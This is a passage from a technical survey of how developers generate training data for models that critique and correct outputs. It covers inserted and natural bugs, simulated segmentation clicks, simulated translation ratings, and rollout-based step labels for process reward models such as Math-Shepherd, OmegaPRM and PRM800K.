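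Another possible explanation is that people insert better errors than rules do. A contractor can read a program and choose a bug that fits it, then make the bug subtler if a critic finds it too easily. Wu and colleagues tried using language models to write the errors, but the models often flagged the mistake in the same step or wrote unnatural-looking errors. The researchers didn't rule out that better prompts would help.

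Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared deliberate errors with accidental ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4 either insert bugs into existing software on purpose or add new features, and kept the cases in which the new feature broke something. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 successful repairs of each kind, after initial training on other bugs. These are its scores on SWE-bench Verified:

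| Additional training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs inserted on purpose | 49.9% |
| Bugs made by accident | 51.9% |
| More bugs from human code changes | 50.7% |

The benchmark has 500 problems, so a two-point difference is about ten problems, averaged over three runs. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on the accidental bugs lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Accidental errors may be better training data, but these results are weak evidence for that.

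Model size probably matters too. Wu and colleagues' models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and couldn't correct errors at all before being trained on inserted ones. Without any special training, ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so OpenAI only had to improve an existing ability. But using a more capable model doesn't fully solve the problem, since Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in Gemini 1.5 Flash.

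The best-supported explanation is the training method. The multiplication models learned to imitate a single response to each error. CriticGPT wrote its own critiques and learned from how people rated them, so its critiques were on-policy even though the bugs were not. Kumar and colleagues provide some direct evidence that on-policy training helps. When they replaced reinforcement learning in SCoRe's second stage with repeated fine-tuning on successful corrections, the improvement between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. The ratings may not have to come from people, since developers have also trained critics by reinforcement learning without human ratings.

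Training on inserted errors can still work under some conditions. Ye and colleagues inserted errors into the maths solutions they used for pretraining, each followed by a marker for going back. On some of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to about 95% with the same total amount of training text. The best results came from inserting errors at up to half of the steps. The model rarely copied the errors, because most continuations in its training data were still correct.

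Adding the same data after pretraining was much less effective. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights. The model's accuracy did not improve significantly with any of the settings they tried. Updating all the weights worked, but needed about as much training as starting from scratch. Their problems were also unusually suitable for inserted errors, because nearly all the mistakes were of one type and a program could generate every example of it. Few developers of refiners can pretrain a model or list every possible error so easily.

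For most developers, then, it is safer to use inserted errors as known answers for judging a critic's output than as examples for the critic to copy. Inserted errors are also more likely to help a model that repairs another model's work than one that has to correct its own.

### Checks to run before training

A developer can find many of these problems before a full training run. The checks below all need some natural errors, preferably from the model whose output the refiner will correct.

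The coverage check takes the least effort. The developer collects about 100 natural errors, generates many inserted errors at the same places, and counts how many of the natural errors appear among them. If coverage is low, the refiner won't be trained on some of the errors it has to fix. The developer can conclude much less from high coverage, as the multiplication experiment showed, and should also measure how often the inserted errors fall where the model tends to fail. To find those places, the developer can have the model attempt each step several times, then insert more errors where its attempts are often wrong.

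Exact matches are rare in essays or long programs, so the developer has to compare types of error instead. Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort bugs into types. The accidental bugs had a similar mix of types to real bugs, while most of the deliberate ones belonged to two types. But bugs with a similar mix of types can still differ in other ways. The code changes that introduced the accidental bugs averaged 4,376 tokens (words or parts of words) across 4.2 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files for the changes in SWE-bench Verified.

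The second check is to train a classifier to tell inserted errors from natural ones. It should see equal numbers of both, from the same kinds of task, and the developer should test it on new examples. If it is right only about half the time, it can't tell them apart, but if it is right nearly every time, the inserted errors contain some clue that a refiner could also learn to rely on. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) gives the example of variable names that a program has obviously generated. OpenAI trained similar classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and this was difficult for small models, which shows that the bugs were subtle but not that they resembled natural ones.

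One test of inserted errors is whether people can tell them from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers tried to tell real bugs from synthetic ones and were right in 55% of 377 attempts, slightly better than guessing. A weaker test is whether each error looks plausible. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an expert judged 27 of 30 inserted bugs plausible, while a model judge gave high marks for realism to just under half of the bugs it assessed.

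Even a good classifier can miss the problem with the multiplication errors, because the inserted errors could look exactly like natural ones. It may help to compare the probabilities that the model to be trained assigns to inserted and natural errors. Natural errors usually have a high probability, since the model generated them. If most inserted errors have a very low probability, the refiner may learn to look for improbable text instead of mistakes.

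The most informative check is to train a small trial refiner and compare its performance on unseen inserted and natural errors. Fifty natural errors are enough to detect a large drop, such as from correcting 99% of inserted errors to correcting 40% of natural ones. The margin of error on the 40% is about 14 percentage points with 50 errors and about 7 with 200. The test set should also include correct outputs in realistic proportions, to measure how many false alarms the refiner will raise.

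Errors that someone has already noticed are easy to collect but make the test too easy, so the developer should also have people search a random sample of outputs for errors. Practical use can still reveal other problems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that checks all of the company's internal code changes and gets positive reactions from developers over 80% of the time. Using it on real work exposed difficulties that fixed benchmarks had missed.

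If the trial refiner does badly on natural errors, training it on a small number of them may be enough to improve it. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev trained their detector first on about 147,000 inserted bugs, then on 626 real ones mixed with about 119,000 correct functions. This greatly reduced the mismatch and worked better than training on either dataset alone or on both together from the start. The natural errors used for training have to be separate from those in the test set.

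When an automatic test can identify failures, the refiner can also supply new errors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) starts with inserted bugs, has a model try to repair them, and turns its failed repairs into new training problems. These new bugs are natural errors made by the model being trained, and the original tests can still check later repairs.

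## Simulating a user's corrections from a known answer

When developers already have the correct output for every training input, such as hand-drawn outlines of the objects in each photograph, they can run the model, compare its output with the correct one, and calculate which errors a user would have pointed out. The user is simulated, but the errors are real because the model made them.

Simulating corrections is the usual way to train interactive image segmentation tools. The user clicks on an object, the tool marks the pixels that seem to belong to it, and the user clicks on mistakes until the result is good enough. For the refiner, x is the photograph, y0 is the current mask (the set of marked pixels), f is the clicks and y1 is the correct mask.

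Clicks recorded in advance are a poor replacement because the feedback depends on the model's predictions, which change throughout training (*Dynamic Prompt Generation for Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation Training*, 2025). People would have to keep clicking on new mistakes, which *Easy3D* (2025), a paper on segmenting three-dimensional scenes, calls unfeasible.

### Where the simulated user clicks

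Schön, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *SkipClick*, describe the common rule:

1. Compare the current mask with the correct one to find the missed pixels and the wrongly included pixels.
2. For each of these pixels, compute the distance to the nearest pixel that doesn't have the same kind of error.
3. Click on the pixel with the largest distance.
4. Make the click positive if the model missed that pixel, and negative if it wrongly included it.

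In the grid below, the object is five pixels wide and three high. The model has found the left part (O), missed the right part (M), and wrongly included the shadow underneath (W). The numbers are the distances from step 2.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| Row 2 | · | O | O | M 1 | M 1 | M 1 | · |
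| Row 3 | · | O | O | M 1 | M 2 | M 1 | · |
| Row 4 | · | O | O | M 1 | M 1 | M 1 | · |
| Row 5 | · | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | · |
| Row 6 | · | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | W 1 | · |
| Row 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

The largest distance is 2, so the simulated user puts a positive click in row 3, column 5. The shadow contains more wrong pixels, 10 against 9, but it is too thin for any of them to be far from its edge. Some researchers use a rule that would correct the shadow first. *UniPro* (2026), a medical tool, clicks on the centre of the largest connected error region. Here that region is the shadow, and its centre lies in column 4 between rows 5 and 6.

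Researchers usually score a mask by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct mask, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. Here the IoU is 6/25 = 0.24. If the model responds to the click by filling in the missing part, the IoU rises to 15/25 = 0.60, and a negative click that removes the shadow would bring it to 1. Researchers then report how many clicks a model needs to reach a threshold such as 0.90, and usually stop counting at 20. This example takes three clicks, including the one that produced the first mask.

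Developers often adjust the details. *RBA* (2026), which outlines blood vessels, ignores a 7 × 7 window around every earlier click so that the simulated user doesn't keep clicking in the same place. It also penalises the model during training if a round makes the mask worse.

### Why training also uses random clicks

Most benchmarks place their clicks by the same deepest-point rule. Schön and colleagues warn that a model trained only on such clicks would overfit to the benchmark and be less useful to people, who click in other places. They therefore start each training example with up to 24 random clicks and then add three rounds of simulated corrections. *Clore* (2026), a tool for microscope images of tissue, also mixes random clicks with up to three corrections. It occasionally resets the clicks to imitate a user who removes some.

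The number of clicks also has to vary during training. *autoPET IV challenge* (2025) trained three models to find tumours in scans. The model always trained with the full set of clicks had the best overlap score in cross-validation, 0.75, but did very badly when given few clicks or none. A model trained with a varying number scored 0.72 and was the most stable, improving steadily as it received more clicks.

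### What real clicks look like

Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) collected 475,544 clicks from crowd workers for *RClicks* to find out where people really click. Of these, 185,349 were first clicks on an object and 290,195 were corrections to masks from three existing models.

Each worker saw the photograph, then the object cut out on a grey background, then the photograph again, and clicked from memory. The researchers chose this display because it influenced people less than the alternatives. People shown a black-and-white silhouette, for example, tended to click on its geometric centre. Collecting all the clicks cost about $1,300, or 0.3 cents each, partly because the work needs no expertise and partly because the workers earned only about $1.50 an hour.

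Real clicks are spread over the object. The deepest point is usually near the most popular place, but for some objects it is far away, and others have several popular places. Antonov and colleagues therefore trained a click model to predict how likely people are to click on each pixel. They made its training targets as follows:

1. Count the real clicks on each pixel.
2. Blur the counts, so that pixels near a click also get some probability.
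3. Multiply the result by a slightly blurred mask of the error region, which removes nearly all the probability outside it.
4. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The click model receives the photograph, the correct mask and the error region. The researchers compared its clicks with real ones on photographs it had not seen, using a statistical test for each object:

| How the simulation chooses a pixel | Objects with no significant difference from real clicks |
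|---|---|
| All pixels in the region are equally likely | 10% |
| Pixels that attract the eye are more likely | 13% |
| Deeper pixels are more likely | 14% |
| Trained click model | 55% |

The 55% is better than it looks, because real clicks on computers matched real clicks on phones for only 62% to 70% of objects in a similar test. On four other photo collections, the click model matched real clicks for 48% to 50% of objects, and the depth-based simulation did so for 22% to 26%.

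Segmentation models score worse when tested with realistic clicks. Antonov and colleagues report that the standard rule understates the number of clicks needed to reach an IoU of 0.90 by 5% to 29%, depending on the model and the photographs. These percentages are averages over objects, and the effect on the total number of clicks can be smaller. For the model with the 29% increase, the average number of clicks rose by 18%, from 4.66 to 5.49.

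The researchers also ranked the possible clicks by likelihood and divided them into ten groups of equal total probability. Users who always clicked in the least likely group would need 3% to 79% more clicks than users who always clicked in the most likely group. A developer who tests only with the standard rule won't see this variation.

Sporring (2026) points out in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* that *RClicks* doesn't show that also training refiners on the click model, though a natural step, produces better refiners. Accurately predicting where people click doesn't guarantee better training, and the random clicks that developers already use may provide much of the benefit.

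### Simulated users in medicine

Antonov and colleagues caution that their click model may not apply to medical images, and medical researchers still simulate users mostly with simple rules. These researchers disagree about how far to trust the simulations. Winter, Wimmer and colleagues (2026), in *MEOW*, consider simulated users sufficient for both training and evaluation. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) accepts them for comparing versions of a model, but not as evidence that a tool saves clinicians time. A simulated user finds every error instantly, whereas a doctor has to scroll through the scan to find errors, gets tired, and may accept a wrong outline because the tool suggested it.

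The second objection is mainly about evaluation, and seems right. The review recommends moving from simulation to recorded human sessions, then to studies with clinicians and limited use in practice. *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation* (2025) suggests counting interactions and estimating the effort of placing each one, which requires user studies. These studies tend to be small. The usability test of *nnInteractive* (2025), a tool for three-dimensional scans, involved one radiologist and 12 tumours. Sporring describes a larger case in which a physician corrected a model's outlines of 933 hearts while the model continued to learn. The last ten took 122 seconds each on average, compared with 421 seconds by hand.

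*TriSegAgent* (2026) replaces the rule with a language model that can read images. The model selects where to click from the scan and the current mask, without the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled scans. Other medical agents learned to click by imitating rule-based simulators. Sporring warns that copying a click generator doesn't show that the generator behaves like a person.

### Simulated ratings for translations

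For language tasks, a program can compare the model's text with a reference text written by a person. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) used this comparison to simulate people who rate translations. The basic rating was sentence-level BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with the reference. A rating is much less informative than a click because it doesn't show where the translation is wrong. The researchers also used the ratings to train a translator instead of a refiner.

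To imitate human ratings, which are less exact than BLEU, the simulation distorts the scores in three ways. The table shows each distortion applied to a translation with s = 0.34.

| What it imitates | Formula | Resulting rating |
|---|---|---|
| A coarse rating scale | round(g × s) / g, with g = 5 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement between people | A random draw around s, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 × s for scores below 0.5 | Between 0.12 and 0.56 about two-thirds of the time |
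| A harsh rater | s^ρ, with ρ = 2 | 0.12 |

A ρ below 1 gives a generous rater. The researchers based the size of the disagreement on real ratings of 7,200 translations.

With undistorted ratings, one round of training raised the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Realistic disagreement was the most damaging distortion, reducing these gains by about 30%. Most degrees of harshness or generosity reduced them by at most a tenth, and a scale with six or more values did no harm.

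### Human and synthetic teachers

In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) compared real and synthetic written feedback. They trained a small question-answering model on 1,000 questions about films, had it answer 10,000 more, and asked crowd workers to reply to each answer as a teacher would. The workers could see the correct answers. A program wrote the synthetic replies from templates.

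The model then learned to predict the teacher's replies and to repeat answers that had earned a reward for being correct. Predicting a reply such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" requires some knowledge of the right answer, so the model can learn from its mistakes.

| Feedback on the 10,000 answers | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Synthetic, only "right" or "wrong" | 41% |
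| Written by people | 44% |
| Synthetic, an equal mix of the two synthetic kinds | 48% |
| Synthetic, with the correct answer after each mistake | 49% |

The content of the feedback mattered more than whether a person wrote it. People's replies worked better than a bare verdict but worse than templates that always gave the answer, probably because people sometimes gave only a hint and their wording varied widely. Human feedback was still valuable, since training on it plus 1,000 questions with correct answers gave about the same result as training on 5,000 such questions alone (43%).

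The clean templates make training easier, but a refiner has to understand the messier replies that real users give. This experiment tested answers to new questions, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on templates would follow a real person's correction.

### Adding noise on purpose

The same trade-off appears in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, which simulates people who compare two responses from a chatbot. These comparisons have no known answer, so language models replace the annotators. *AlpacaFarm* uses 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts. They agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single human annotator.

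They then reversed 25% of the simulated preference labels at random. This lowers the expected agreement to 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 58%, but makes training behave more as it does with human labels. Training against a reward model based on human labels eventually led to over-optimization, and the noisy simulation reproduced this. Labels from a single GPT-4 annotator did not, so a developer using only those would have wrongly concluded that more training was always better.

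However, the noise made the final model worse. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the preference labels | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| None, the model before this training | 44% |
| Noisy simulation | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The noisy simulation is useful for choosing a training method because it produced almost the same ranking of methods as human data. But a developer who wants to use the model itself should train it on the most consistent labels available.

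This is consistent with using random clicks in segmentation, because a click at an unusual place in an error region still gives the refiner true information. Varying the position and wording of feedback is therefore safer than making some of it false, as reversing a label does.

### When the simulation fails

Users can be wrong in ways that a simulation doesn't cover. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles on eBay. The ratings did not correlate with those of bilingual experts, although the experts also agreed poorly with each other. One title, about bean seeds, averaged 1.0 stars from users and 4.66 from experts. The researchers suspect that some users were rating the product, the picture or their purchase.

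Training directly on these eBay ratings worked no better than training on random ones, and more of them would not have solved the problem. By contrast, the raters Nguyen and colleagues simulated disagreed with each other but still gave better translations higher scores on average, so a model could learn from enough of their ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues got better results by recording the words users had searched for before clicking on a product and rewarding translations that used those words. The share of search words in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%.

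Simulated feedback can also be more precise than real feedback. A simulated user in segmentation always clicks on a real error, and the best templates in the dialogue experiment always supplied the answer, but one of the human teachers wrote only, "There were many options and this one was not among them." A refiner trained only on precise feedback may not learn to find errors by itself. Including some vague feedback in training would give it practice, and a few hundred real corrections would show how vague users tend to be.

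The method also fails when an input has several correct outputs but the developer has only one of them. A good translation can get a low BLEU score because it uses different words from the reference, so the simulated user asks the refiner to fix something that isn't wrong. Comparing each attempt with the closest of several references reduces this problem. The problem is harder to avoid in mathematics, where a valid solution may share no steps with the reference, so developers often compare only the final answers and use rollout labelling to find the faulty step.

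## Finding the faulty step when only the final answer is known

If the answer to a maths problem is 13, a program can reject any solution that ends in 12, but it can't tell which step went wrong. To find the step, developers usually train a process reward model, which scores each step and can therefore act as a critic that marks the first bad one. Training one requires a large set of solutions with labelled steps. OpenAI had people write the labels in 2023, but most later projects have estimated them from final answers.

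### PRM800K, the human-labelled set

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, introduced PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. About 95% of the labels come from this procedure:

1. The model wrote many solutions to each problem.
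2. The researchers' current process reward model scored them, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer.
3. A labeller marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a worked solution.
4. The researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels so far and started again, for ten rounds in total.

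The second step saves people from labelling solutions with obvious mistakes. Using their largest reward model in place of human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Stopping at the first mistake also saves work, and labellers don't have to decide whether a step that follows logically from a mistake counts as correct.

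Few groups have repeated the exercise. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test, and OpenAI kept testing them with hidden questions. It collected 1,085,590 labels and dropped about a quarter, either because they served only for quality control or because the labeller couldn't complete the task. If each label took one minute, which is only a guess, the full set took about 18,000 hours of skilled work. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labelling of every step prohibitively expensive at scale. OpenAI also published the dataset, so other researchers can reuse it, although it covers the mistakes of a single model from 2023.

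### Rollout labelling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judge a step by how often a model can still reach the right answer after it. They cut a solution off after the step, have a model write N different continuations, and compare each final answer with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

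soft label = number of continuations that reach the right answer / N

Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 8 pencils and packs the rest into bags of 4. It fills 13 bags, but a model's solution ends in 12. With eight continuations from each step, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Continuations that reach 13 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
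| 2. 60 − 12 = 48 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3. 48 ÷ 4 = 12 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is wrong because the shop sold 8 pencils, not 12. Six of its eight continuations carry on from 48 and end in 12. The other two correct the mistake to 60 − 8 = 52 and reach 13. Step 2 therefore gets a hard label of 1, and the first error appears to be step 3, where the arithmetic is fine. The soft label of 0.25 suggests an error in step 2 but doesn't prove it. On a difficult problem, a correct step could also get 0.25 because the model usually fails later on.

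Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. If each continuation from a wrong step has a probability q of recovering, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

For q = 0.05, the probability is 19% with four continuations, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. Too few continuations cause the opposite error. If a continuation from a correct step succeeds only 10% of the time, eight continuations all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the correct step then gets a 0.

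Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It fell when they used more, which they attributed to continuations recovering from wrong steps. The labels were also noticeably worse when the model writing the continuations had not been trained on the same questions.

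Results on other tasks vary widely. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applied the method to writing software tests, and reviewers left 404 of 450 labels (90%) unchanged. They were checking existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), Xie, Xu and colleagues found that hard labels matched human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps on the harder problems in PRM800K, depending on the model that wrote the continuations.

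Even labels this noisy can be useful for training. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, trained a reward model on them, and used it in reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B, a small open model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when the reward model scored only whole solutions.

### Searching for the first error

Eight continuations from every step of a ten-step solution make 80 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this with a method called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. Suppose a solution has eight steps and goes wrong at step 7:

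1. Sample continuations after step 4. Two of eight succeed, so the error must come later.
2. Sample after step 6, halfway through the rest. Four of eight succeed, so the error is in step 7 or 8.
3. Sample after step 7. None succeed, so step 7 is the first error.

This takes 24 continuations instead of 64. For a solution with M steps and k continuations per tested step, the total number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM, so the reduction is larger for longer solutions.

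The search relies on continuations never recovering from a mistake. If the error were at step 3 and even one continuation after step 4 reached the correct answer, the search would move on to steps 5 to 8 and miss the error.

OmegaPRM also keeps all the continuations and searches some of the failed ones for further errors. It favours surprising failures, using the score

0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length/500)

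where c is the share of continuations from the same point that succeeded, and length is the number of tokens in the failed one. A failed continuation of 250 tokens scores 0.87 if 7 of 8 from that point succeeded, and 0.56 if only 2 of 8 did. A second term, added to this score, favours points that the search has rarely visited. The aim is similar to OpenAI's choice of convincing wrong solutions, since both methods look for mistakes in solutions that seemed likely to succeed.

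With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. They report that Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of this gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking the most common answer, which gave 67.2% without a reward model. Weighting the votes with their reward model added 2.2 points, while one trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points.

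### Rollouts, a model judge and people compared

A reward model can be good at choosing answers without being good at finding errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested both abilities in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels. Two of these, the rollout labels and the judge labels, covered the same solutions. The judge labels came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each solution and assessed its steps directly.

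To measure error-finding, they used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error or confirmed that there is none. The problems range from grade school to olympiad level. The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and b is the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores 0.

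| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step (average F1) | Choosing the best of eight answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts are a poor measure of whether a step is correct, because the chance of reaching the right answer also depends on the model writing the continuations. The results by difficulty support this. On GSM8K, where the model can nearly always finish the problem, rollout labels gave the highest F1, at 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, rollout labels gave 19.8 against 44.3. The model trained on them accepted only 54% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared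 with 86% for the model trained on human labels. The rollout-trained model had probably learned to treat steps in hard problems as wrong because the continuations so often failed.

The order reverses in the last column because best-of-eight selection is scored only on the final answer. A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer, especially on hard problems. A strict checker gives such a solution a low score and may pick one with a wrong answer instead. A rollout-trained model does this less often because it has learned to predict whether the final answer will be right. ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake, and a model trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of them on average. The same model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found it in 3.8%.

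The differences in the last column are also small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three reward models. A developer who wants a critic to guide a refiner should therefore give more weight to the F1 scores than to the best-of-eight result, which matters more when the reward model is used to choose among several finished revisions.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

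Rollouts and the judge make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. Training on that subset worked much better than training on all the rollout labels, and about as well as training on all the judge's labels.

Agreement between rollouts and the judge is a good filter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose rollouts locate the error correctly 60% of the time and the judge 70%, their mistakes are independent, and when both are wrong they choose the same step one time in five. They would agree on the right step in 42% of cases and on a wrong one in 2.4%. The filter would keep 44% of the data, and about 95% of that would be correct. Real mistakes are less independent, because a confusing solution can cause errors in both methods. The filter probably also removes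 many of the hardest examples.

With a larger collection, the filter cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on these reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K and 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. It reached 67.6% when choosing the best of eight answers, finally beating the majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation before counting a step as correct, and results got worse as the requirement rose. Requiring three successful continuations out of eight would have caught the mistake in the pencil problem, but it would also reject correct steps in problems the model seldom solves.

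Outside maths, a judge can be more reliable on some types of step than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of a system that searches for information and then answers a question. On a sample of 50 attempts, the model's labels matched the researchers' own 84% of the time. In a separate check against a stronger model, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for the answers, 0.52 for the searches and 0.12 for the reasoning in between.

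### From step labels to a refiner

A process reward model supplies only the feedback, f. The refiner also needs corrected solutions to learn from, and rollout labelling has already produced these as a by-product. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, build training examples from the successful continuations. For the pencil problem, an example would look like this:

| Part | Content |
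|---|---|
| x | The problem |
| y0 | The three-step solution that ends in 12 |
| f | A marker in front of step 2, the first wrong step |
| y1 | Step 1, followed by a continuation from it that succeeds: 60 − 8 = 52, 52 ÷ 4 = 13 |

Label quality matters here because the hard labels from the earlier table would put the marker in front of step 3, and y1 would keep the false 60 − 12 = 48 before going back to correct it. Havrilla and colleagues guard against this by rejecting continuations that don't use the results of the steps before them. The two continuations that recovered from step 2 never use 48, so they no longer count as successes, and step 2 correctly gets a 0. This check works for arithmetic but would be hard to apply to an essay.

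They trained two refiners for each size of Llama 2. The local refiner receives the marked location, which at test time comes from a reward model trained on the step labels. The global refiner sees only the problem and the first attempt. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K:

| Refiner | Wrong first attempts that it fixed |
|---|---|
| Global, without a location | 28.1% |
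| Local, with the location from a reward model for whole solutions | 26.2% |
| Local, with the location from the step-level reward model | 28.3% |
| Global or local, whichever succeeds | 41.2% |

Surprisingly, giving the refiner a predicted error location didn't help on average. The predictions were often wrong, and the local refiner also has to continue from the steps before the marker. If those steps lead to a division that the model can't do, starting again with another approach may work better. The two refiners fixed quite different problems, so together they fixed many more than either did alone.

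Neither refiner was good at recognising when an attempt was already correct, and applying them to every first attempt barely improved the overall score. Havrilla and colleagues therefore used a reward model that scores whole solutions to choose among the first attempt and the two revisions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, about 8 points higher than from choosing the best of three fresh attempts. The experiment used no human-marked error locations, so it doesn't show how much accurate locations would improve the local refiner.

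### Correcting the noise

Two later methods try to improve rollout labels without a large judge. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first compared rollout labels with the human marks in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the error too early were most common on problems the model could rarely solve. With a strong model, labels that placed it too late were most common on problems the model usually solved, because it could recover from its mistakes.

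They therefore measure how often the model solves each problem from the start, and call this its self-confidence. The method has three parts:

- For problems with high self-confidence, treat solutions with the right answer as fully correct, without any further sampling.
- Use rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer, again for problems with high self-confidence.
- For steps up to two places before the apparent error, replace the hard label with min(soft label / self-confidence, 1).

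Suppose the model solves the pencil problem in 7 of 8 attempts, so its self-confidence is 0.875. The first apparent error is step 3, so the new label for step 2 is 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.29 instead of 1. The label for step 1 is 0.875 / 0.875 = 1. Dividing by a low self-confidence raises the label, so a good step in a harder problem has its label reduced less.

A 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench with 197,000 samples, slightly higher than the 56.5 for PRM800K. Ding and colleagues report that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can produce good labels this way, with 6% of the usual compute.

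Xie and colleagues use a small judge only to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under test. If one does, they count the continuation as a failure for the tested step. In the pencil problem, this would remove both recoveries from step 2. Agreement with the human labels in PRM800K rose from 61–67% to 67–71%.

They then train a reward model on the corrected labels and use its scores to revise them. Wherever a score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They retrain and repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that consistently misjudges some kind of step could add its mistakes to its own training data, but in this experiment each round helped. Average F1 was 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels, 44.3 with the small judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training.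 In one example, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The first model scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one scored it 35.8.

### Training without any answers

All of these rollout methods need the right final answer for every training problem. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without both answers and step labels. They write a plus or minus sign after each step and look at how probable a general language model finds those signs. The score for a first error at step j is

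log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), summed over all steps t before j

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.95 after step 1 of the pencil solution, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3. Without the logarithms, the scores are:

| Position of the first error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.6 | 0.57 |
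| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.27 |

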